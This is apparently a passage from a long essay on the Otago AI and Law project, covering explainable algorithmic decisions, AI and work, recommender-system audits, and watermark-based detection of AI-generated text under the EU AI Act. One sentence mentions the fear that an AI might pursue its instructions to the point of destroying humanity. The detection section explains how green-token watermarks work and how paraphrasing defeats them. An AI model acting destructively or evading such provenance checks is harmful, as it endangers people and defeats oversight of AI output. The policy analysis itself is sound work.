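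Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance refers to matter and forces, the design stance to how the parts of a thing work together, and the intentional stance to beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she is saving for a house. An account of her neurons would be longer and would not help anyone understand her choice. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should also take the intentional stance, because they serve the same purpose as the explanation of Mary's choice. People need to know which considerations counted and how much, and they rarely need to know the inner workings of a neural network.

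Such explanations already exist. In the authors' car insurance example, a driver learns which factors raised or lowered the predicted risk of an accident, such as age, experience and trips at night. In another form of explanation, the driver learns what would have changed the result, such as that the policy would have cost less if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. Software can often work this out by varying the inputs and checking how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings.

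The authors would set the standard by what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions and medical screening would need regular independent reviews of their results. For low-stakes uses, a certificate of competence might be enough. They count recommender systems, the software that chooses what social media users see, as low-stakes, which is hard to reconcile with Knott's later work. The one exception to equal treatment is that regulators could fairly demand more of machines than of people if machines could become far more accurate and less biased.

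Later research lends some support to their diagnosis. Young (2022) reports on a study by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms more than to opaque doctors, judges and recruiters because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

### The case for a double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in the journal *AI & Society*, defending a double standard. They had discussed their ideas with Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan at Otago, and Zerilli commented on a draft.

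Günther and Kasirzadeh begin with the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and the automatic stability system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. This description doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Nobody can yet take a brain apart in this way or rebuild it, but people can do both with software and are responsible for how they build it. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore think that people should demand more of software.

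This argument refutes the claim that everyday reasons are all anyone should want from a machine. It is a weaker objection to the 2019 paper's main point, which was about what to tell the people affected. An accident investigator needs the design, while someone refused a loan needs to know what counted against them. A regulator could require both and give each to the people who can use it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that the workings of some networks do not translate into reasons. A network may recognise a dog in a photograph from an arithmetical combination of pixel values that nobody has a word for. Other software can produce a plausible approximation, but nobody can verify that it matches what the network did. They are right, but their fallback, a description of the network's design, would not give an applicant reasons either. Their point better supports keeping such models away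 from decisions about people. It also applies poorly to tools like RoC*RoI, whose inputs anyone can understand.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill makes a stronger objection, because he grants that people are as opaque as machines. He focuses instead on how the hidden processes behave. Human brains evolved slowly and work in much the same way in everyone, so people know roughly what mistakes to expect. AI systems differ in their data, goals and design, and change quickly. They may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. Hill also cites the fear that an AI might pursue its instructions to the point of destroying humanity, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

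Hill gives a good reason to be stricter with machines, but requiring more explanation may not be the right remedy. As he points out, a plausible list of reasons could hide a strange process. Independent testing on many cases, which the 2019 authors already wanted for high-stakes decisions, would be more likely to expose such a process. Hill's argument implies that a new AI system should face more of this testing than a new judge does.

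Zerilli has since stated his position more cautiously. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, he says that an everyday explanation will "often" be enough to show whether an automated decision is justified, and he discusses when people need a deeper one. He and Kasirzadeh have also become collaborators, editing the 2026 collection *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with Nyholm. It includes a pair of chapters on whether explanations are morally necessary by Emily Sullivan and David Danks, who both doubt that current methods of explaining AI achieve what people want from them.

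### What work is worth

The second phase of the project, on employment, suited Maclaurin's interests better than Zerilli's. The team held roundtables in Oxford and Dunedin, and in 2019 Maclaurin spoke twice to members of parliament about jobs. Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin published *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand* in May 2021. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, they found that AI was already having significant effects on many jobs and expected it to change New Zealanders' lives and work profoundly over the next ten to twenty years.

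They cover employment in one chapter and the changing nature and value of work in another. In a September 2019 seminar called "Why Work?", Maclaurin had explained why the value of work matters. In the abstract, published by the University of Otago, he noted that forecasts differ widely. Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* is grim, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* is guardedly optimistic, and Kinley Salmon welcomes the change in *Jobs, Robots and Us*, a book on New Zealand. All three books predict that work will change radically.

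Maclaurin contrasted the fear of losing work with Bertrand Russell's claim that people work far too much and that the belief that work is virtuous causes immense harm. If Russell is right, a machine that halves the working week is good news, provided that people keep their incomes. But if work also gives people skills, company and a sense of purpose, money alone will not make up for losing it. A government needs to know which of these is true before it can decide whether to protect jobs or incomes, and it cannot learn this from a forecast of job losses. The television programme Newshub covered the hopeful side of the 2021 report, with the headline that AI could one day help New Zealanders "work less but get paid the same".

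The question has stayed relevant longer than most forecasts from that time. In the collection that Nyholm and colleagues edited, Daniel Susskind writes about the future of work and Kate Vredenburgh sets out an egalitarian vision of it. Both consider inequality and whether people will have meaningful work, as well as the number of jobs. At Otago, Maclaurin has supervised Daniel Guppy's doctoral research on the effects of AI on work.

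### A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence

All five members of the project wrote *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* with two outside authors, John Danaher and Merel Noorman. MIT Press published it in February 2021, with Zerilli again as first author. The book is for readers without technical training and covers how AI affects them as customers, tenants, students, patients, prisoners and voters.

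The book brings together work the team had published separately. It has chapters on transparency and control, the subjects of the two 2019 papers, and on government algorithms and employment, the subjects of the two phases of the project. Zerilli promoted it with an article in *The Conversation*, calling public confusion about AI a threat to democracy.

### Later work

In his most recent paper, "On all fronts: how to end aviation exceptionalism" (2026), Maclaurin and his co-authors argue that demand for international flights has grown exponentially while aircraft makers have made only modest progress on low-carbon technology. They also blame the international aviation regime for encouraging people to fly without limit. Maclaurin's work on AI since 2021 has mostly been talks and advice.

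Zerilli has stayed closer to the project's subjects. After research posts at Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh, he is now senior lecturer in digital law at King's College London, where he directs an online master's programme. While at Edinburgh he gave an interview to a philanthropic funder of his research, published as Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. He based the case for regulating AI on the republican idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. He argued that large technology companies have this power over their users, so governments should limit it without waiting for companies to abuse it.

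Zerilli's first proposed remedy was an oversight body that would set standards, accredit and audit. He also wanted compulsory assessment of tools before use and audits afterwards, a firmer position than the 2019 report's formal recommendation. Companies would have to disclose their source code, ideally to the oversight body, in a form that journalists, judges and curious citizens could understand. The 2019 paper on transparency had played down the value of inspecting a system's internal workings. Zerilli now seems to think such inspection is worthwhile if a specialist body does most of it.

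Zerilli's own chapter in the 2026 collection, "Group Rights: A Skeptical View", is about privacy. Companies and governments can use large datasets to sort people into groups they do not know they belong to. Anuj Puri argues in the same book that such groups need their own right to privacy, while Zerilli doubts that a group with no awareness of itself can hold rights. His doubts are compatible with the team's earlier concern about error rates among Māori, because a regulator can measure and correct a difference between groups without deciding whether a group has rights.

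## Computer science: Alistair Knott on social media and AI-generated content, and his move to Wellington

### From language and the brain to social media

Before he studied policy, Alistair Knott took a first degree in philosophy and psychology at Oxford and then a master's and a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Ali Knott*. He joined Otago's computer science department as a lecturer in 1998 and became a full professor there in 2021. His technical research is in computational linguistics, which uses computer models to study language, and in programs that model human cognition.

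From 2016 to 2023 he also worked under contract for Soul Machines, an AI company in Auckland. One of its long-running projects was BabyX, a model of how a baby thinks and interacts through a body, which the University of Auckland's *Machine Learning Seminar by Prof. Ali Knott* describes as part of his research. He also contributed to the company's ethics policy. He held this contract throughout the AI and Law project, so he was helping a company build AI while studying how governments should control it.

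On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed the first attack live on Facebook. The University of Otago lists many media appearances by Knott in the weeks that followed. By 19 March he was discussing on the radio whether technology companies could remove such videos and how hard they were trying. In May, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Knott discussed it with the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and co-wrote a response for a working group of New Zealand's AI Forum.

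The timing suggests the attacks drew him to the subject. Until then his public comments had mostly been about government tools and AI in general, and the paper on transparency, which Zerilli was already presenting in August 2018, had ranked recommender systems as low-stakes. In 2020 Knott became one of New Zealand's representatives on the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that publishes reports by independent experts. He later led its social media project with Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at Pisa.

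### An experiment on recommender systems

A recommender system learns from what its users click on. But users can only click on what the system has shown them, so it partly learns from its own earlier recommendations. In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) feared that this loop could push people towards ever narrower and more harmful material.

For example, suppose a user clicks on 10% of the angry political posts in a feed and 8% of everything else. The feed starts out half angry, and the system fills each new feed in proportion to the clicks on the last one. The ratio of angry posts to other posts then grows by a factor of 10/8 = 1.25 each time. After ten rounds it is about 9.3 to 1, and angry posts fill about 90% of the feed, although the user's tastes have not changed. Real systems use many other signals, and platforms demote some harmful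 material. The loop is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the feed has made anyone an extremist.

Outside researchers had tried to find out whether recommender systems cause harm by logging what volunteers saw, sending automated accounts to follow recommendations, and analysing the data that platforms make public. Some found serious harm, some found a little and some found none. Knott and colleagues attributed the conflicting results to the methods. If people who watch extremist videos also receive many recommendations for them, the system may have led them to the videos, or it may have recommended the videos because they already liked that kind of content. To distinguish between these explanations, a study has to change the system for some users and not for others.

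Companies routinely give different versions of a recommender system to different groups of users and compare how the groups behave, usually to find out which version keeps people most engaged. The GPAI group proposed adding other measurements to these tests. If a company assigned users to the versions at random, the groups would be alike in everything else, and a difference in their later contact with terrorist content would be an effect of the recommender system.

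The proposed measurements were endpoint metrics and pathway metrics. Endpoint metrics concern terrorist content itself, which few users ever reach, so even a large test might record too few cases to compare. Pathway metrics concern signs of movement towards that content. These signs should be more common, but researchers would have to validate the metrics, because most people who share angry posts about their political opponents never turn to violence.

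The group recommended that each country's communities take the lead in deciding what counts as harmful, and that those who suffer most from online hate have the greatest say. It tried out this kind of consultation in New Zealand. For the experiment itself, it chose terrorist content because companies already shared a database of such material and had promised, through the Christchurch Call, to examine how users reach it.

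The main obstacle was that the study needed a company's consent, and companies had trade secrets and their users' privacy to protect. The group replied that the study would reveal only a system's effects, not its design or anyone's personal data, and that it would use tests the company was already running, so the study itself would not change any user's feed. The New Zealand government invited one company to take part. Several engineers who worked on recommender systems spoke to the group, but only off the record.

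The design has the same weakness as the team's plan for a regulator of government algorithms, in which each agency rates the accuracy of its own tool. The company being examined would run the test and hold the data, so outsiders would need some way to check the results.

### From cooperation to regulation

A year later the study had still not taken place. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) describe the negotiations, including talks with Twitter, in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*. At a Christchurch Call summit that year, the governments of New Zealand and the United States announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft that would use privacy-enhancing technologies from OpenMined. These technologies let an outsider run an agreed calculation on a company's data without seeing the data, which would help solve the problem of independent checking.

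Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter became public as the report was going to press. The group mentioned it in a footnote and added that its discussions went well beyond Twitter, but the purchase shows how fragile a voluntary arrangement can be when it depends on who owns the company.

Most of the group's recommendations in 2022 were about how to negotiate better. Companies had mainly sent lawyers and policy staff to discuss technical questions, so Knott and colleagues asked for engineers to join under non-disclosure agreements. They wanted talks to concentrate on specific pilots without waiting for the privacy technology to mature. They also suggested that an independent regulatory body, standing between companies and governments, could coordinate the pilots. Knott and his co-authors on the 2019 government report had reached a similar conclusion about public agencies.

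The project then focused increasingly on European law. *Governance and Human Rights*, a page from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supports GPAI's work, gives the next step as helping EU bodies implement the Digital Services Act. This law gives outside researchers access to the largest platforms to study risks to society. Knott's group has argued that access should include the right to run experiments on users' feeds, or at least to reanalyse the companies' own experiments. In *AI and political conflict*, his slides for a mid-2025 talk, Knott was confident that the law already gives auditors the power to run such tests. But he also said that proper tests remain hard without access to platforms, so four years after the first report, researchers still lacked the routine access he had asked for.

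### A detector for every foundation model

By 2023 the group was also concerned about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, which could produce text and pictures that people easily mistook for human work. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) proposed that before releasing a new state-of-the-art model, an organisation would have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting its output. The organisation would then have to offer the public a free tool to check whether the model had produced all or part of an item. Knott's fifteen co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Gavaghan commented on a draft.

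They found a precedent in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages between February and November 2019 while it studied possible misuse. Detectors were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but as low as 74% when the model was tuned to a particular subject. OpenAI published no comparable account of the release process for its later, much more capable models.

The group revised the proposal that October in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), extending it to any foundation model intended for public use. They relied less on a general right to know whether a person or a machine wrote something, and compared detection to food labelling, where buyers have no universal right to know every ingredient but have specific needs that justify specific rules. For example, a teacher wants to know how much a student has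 learned, and a patient wants to know how carefully a doctor has checked written advice. The newer argument is better because it does not imply that using AI to write is wrong.

Adding a watermark is one way to make text detectable. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are usually several good options for each. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which the group cites, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary again at each step into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that has the rule can count the green tokens.

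If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. For 200 tokens, that is 100, give or take 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average, and chance would produce one that high in less than one in 100 million texts. A 20-token text with the same proportion has 14 green tokens, and chance would produce at least that many in about one in 17 texts. This is why the group would let a detector decline to judge very short texts.

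Other detectors look for statistical patterns that occur in a model's output without its developer adding them. Knott and colleagues expected these detectors to become less reliable, because developers keep training models to write more like people. This is the main reason for putting the duty on developers, since only they can build detection into the generator.

The group thought a third method deserved more attention. The developer keeps a private log of everything its model produces, and the detector searches the log for matches, much as plagiarism software does. However, storing everything users generate creates a privacy risk.

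### Objections to the proposal

Anyone who wants to hide the origin of a text can run it through paraphrasing software, which replaces many of the marked words. Knott and colleagues accepted that this works quite well against watermarks. It seems to work less well against logs, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning and a search can match on meaning, but they expected people to find ways around logs too. They therefore proposed that the law require a developer to show that its detector was reliable against the evasion methods known at the time, and let the developer choose the technique.

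Detectors also make mistakes. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of human work, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays will wrongly flag 100 of them. In 2023 the group left the acceptable error rate to whoever would interpret the law. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to avoiding false accusations and calls for checks on whether some demographic groups are falsely accused more often.

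Open-source models are the hardest case, because anyone can download one and delete the code that adds the watermark. In 2023 the group replied that most such models are modified versions of a few well-known ones, whose licences could require users to keep the detection code. It conceded that state-backed propagandists would ignore the licences. By 2024 it wanted governments to stop developers from openly releasing the most capable new models. Such a ban would restrict much legitimate research to protect a detection system that determined opponents could still evade, so other dangers would also be needed to justify it.

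The argument about competition supports the group's position, because a company that could lose users by supporting detection before its rivals do has good reason to wait for a rule that binds them too. Knott and colleagues cite a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had had an internal detector for ChatGPT's text for two years without releasing it. The detector was said to be 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it supported detection and a rival did not.

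### What became law

The EU's AI Act now imposes a duty close to the one the group wanted. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.

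The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that date but, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* dates the amendment to 27 July. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

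Article 50(2) mentions neither a demonstration before release nor a free public tool. The tool appears in a code of practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes as voluntary. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies that sign must provide a way to detect their systems' output, in principle free of charge, though there is an exception for some providers with fewer than a million monthly users. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* adds that signatories need not detect content whose marks someone has removed, because the methods are still immature. People can therefore still avoid detection by paraphrasing AI-generated text.

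Anthropic has nonetheless announced a text watermark for future Claude models, and other major developers are adding their own, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Critics complained that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Two of the academics who chaired the drafting of the code replied that this matters only for very short texts. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, the length in the example above.

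Pedreschi was one of those two academics, which is the best evidence that the GPAI group affected the rules. The group's influence on the Act itself is harder to establish. On 14 June 2023, before the group published its report, the European Parliament adopted an amendment on making AI-generated content recognisable. In July Knott and colleagues wrote only that the amendment "appears" to refer to mechanisms like theirs. By October they said that Parliament had made "some reference to our proposal", and in 2024 they called the proposal, along with allied efforts by others, "influential".

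These are the authors' own assessments, and the idea was already in circulation. A 2022 Chinese law required providers to mark such content, and in 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for watermarking. But the group did discuss its proposal with European Commission officials. The Act's preamble also lists logging as a possible method. Other researchers had devised logging, but the group had argued that it needed more attention. The group seems to have helped shape the details of a duty that the EU might well have imposed anyway.

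In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked officials for reports and guidance on detection but placed no duty on developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Who should use the detectors

The 2024 paper assumes that reliable detectors will exist at least some of the time, and addresses who should have to use them. Knott and colleagues would require social media companies to check every post and label any they find to be AI-generated. Users could choose not to see such content, and recommender systems would demote accounts that post large amounts of it for profit. Knott and colleagues think newspapers and broadcasters should also check and label content.

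The Act's preamble appears to waive the duty to disclose AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The group objected that an editor with many machine-written articles to review may soon stop reading them closely, citing the work with Zerilli on the control problem.

The paper is less convincing on freedom of expression. It suggests that someone who posts a text written entirely by AI has not expressed it, so moderating the post may not limit that person's freedom. But people also express themselves by choosing what to share. Few would say that a government could suppress a post of a newspaper article or a protest song because the person sharing it did not write it. The group's milder proposal, to label most such posts and leave them up, does not depend on this argument.

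### The move to Wellington

Knott left Otago in 2022 for the School of Engineering and Computer Science at Victoria University of Wellington. There he directs a group of sixteen that draws on computer science, information management, psychology and business, according to the university's *AI and Society Research Group*. The group holds regular public seminars, and its members include Andrew Lensen, Knott's co-author on the 2026 whitepaper about government AI, and Michael Winikoff, whose article on superintelligence Knott answered in Otago's staff bulletin in 2017.

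The group works closely with CAIPP. Knott's steadiest collaborator there has been David Eyers, who co-authored all three GPAI reports and both journal articles on detection. Andrew Trotman, another Otago computer scientist, has also been a steady collaborator, so Otago remained involved in this research after Knott left.

In the 2025 talk, Knott turned from extremism to political division more generally. He favours bridging-based ranking, in which a recommender system promotes posts that people on both sides of a conflict like. Some of his colleagues had tested it for six months on 6,000 American adults, using a browser extension that reordered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The ranking reduced hostility towards the other party by 1.7%, which he equated to undoing three years of rising polarisation in the United States.

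The experiment also qualifies the argument of the 2021 report, because the researchers compared randomised groups without a platform's help. But they had to recruit every participant, and a sample of 6,000 would probably include too few people who look at terrorist content to measure any effect on them. Researchers still need the companies' help to study that effect.

Knott has also become more willing to confront the platforms than he was during the discreet negotiations of 2021. He argued that the alliance between American technology executives and President Trump gave other countries a strong reason to build their own social media. He thinks the EU should suspend platforms that break the Digital Services Act and support new European ones that let users keep in touch with people elsewhere. However, a suspension would cut millions of people off from their contacts before any replacement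 had been shown to work.

He also supports a treaty against autonomous weapons, as New Zealand has since 2021. Negotiators define such weapons by the lack of "meaningful human control", but have not agreed on what that means. Knott thinks cognitive psychologists should help them decide, because a person supervising a weapon in real time may not be attentive or quick enough to stop it.
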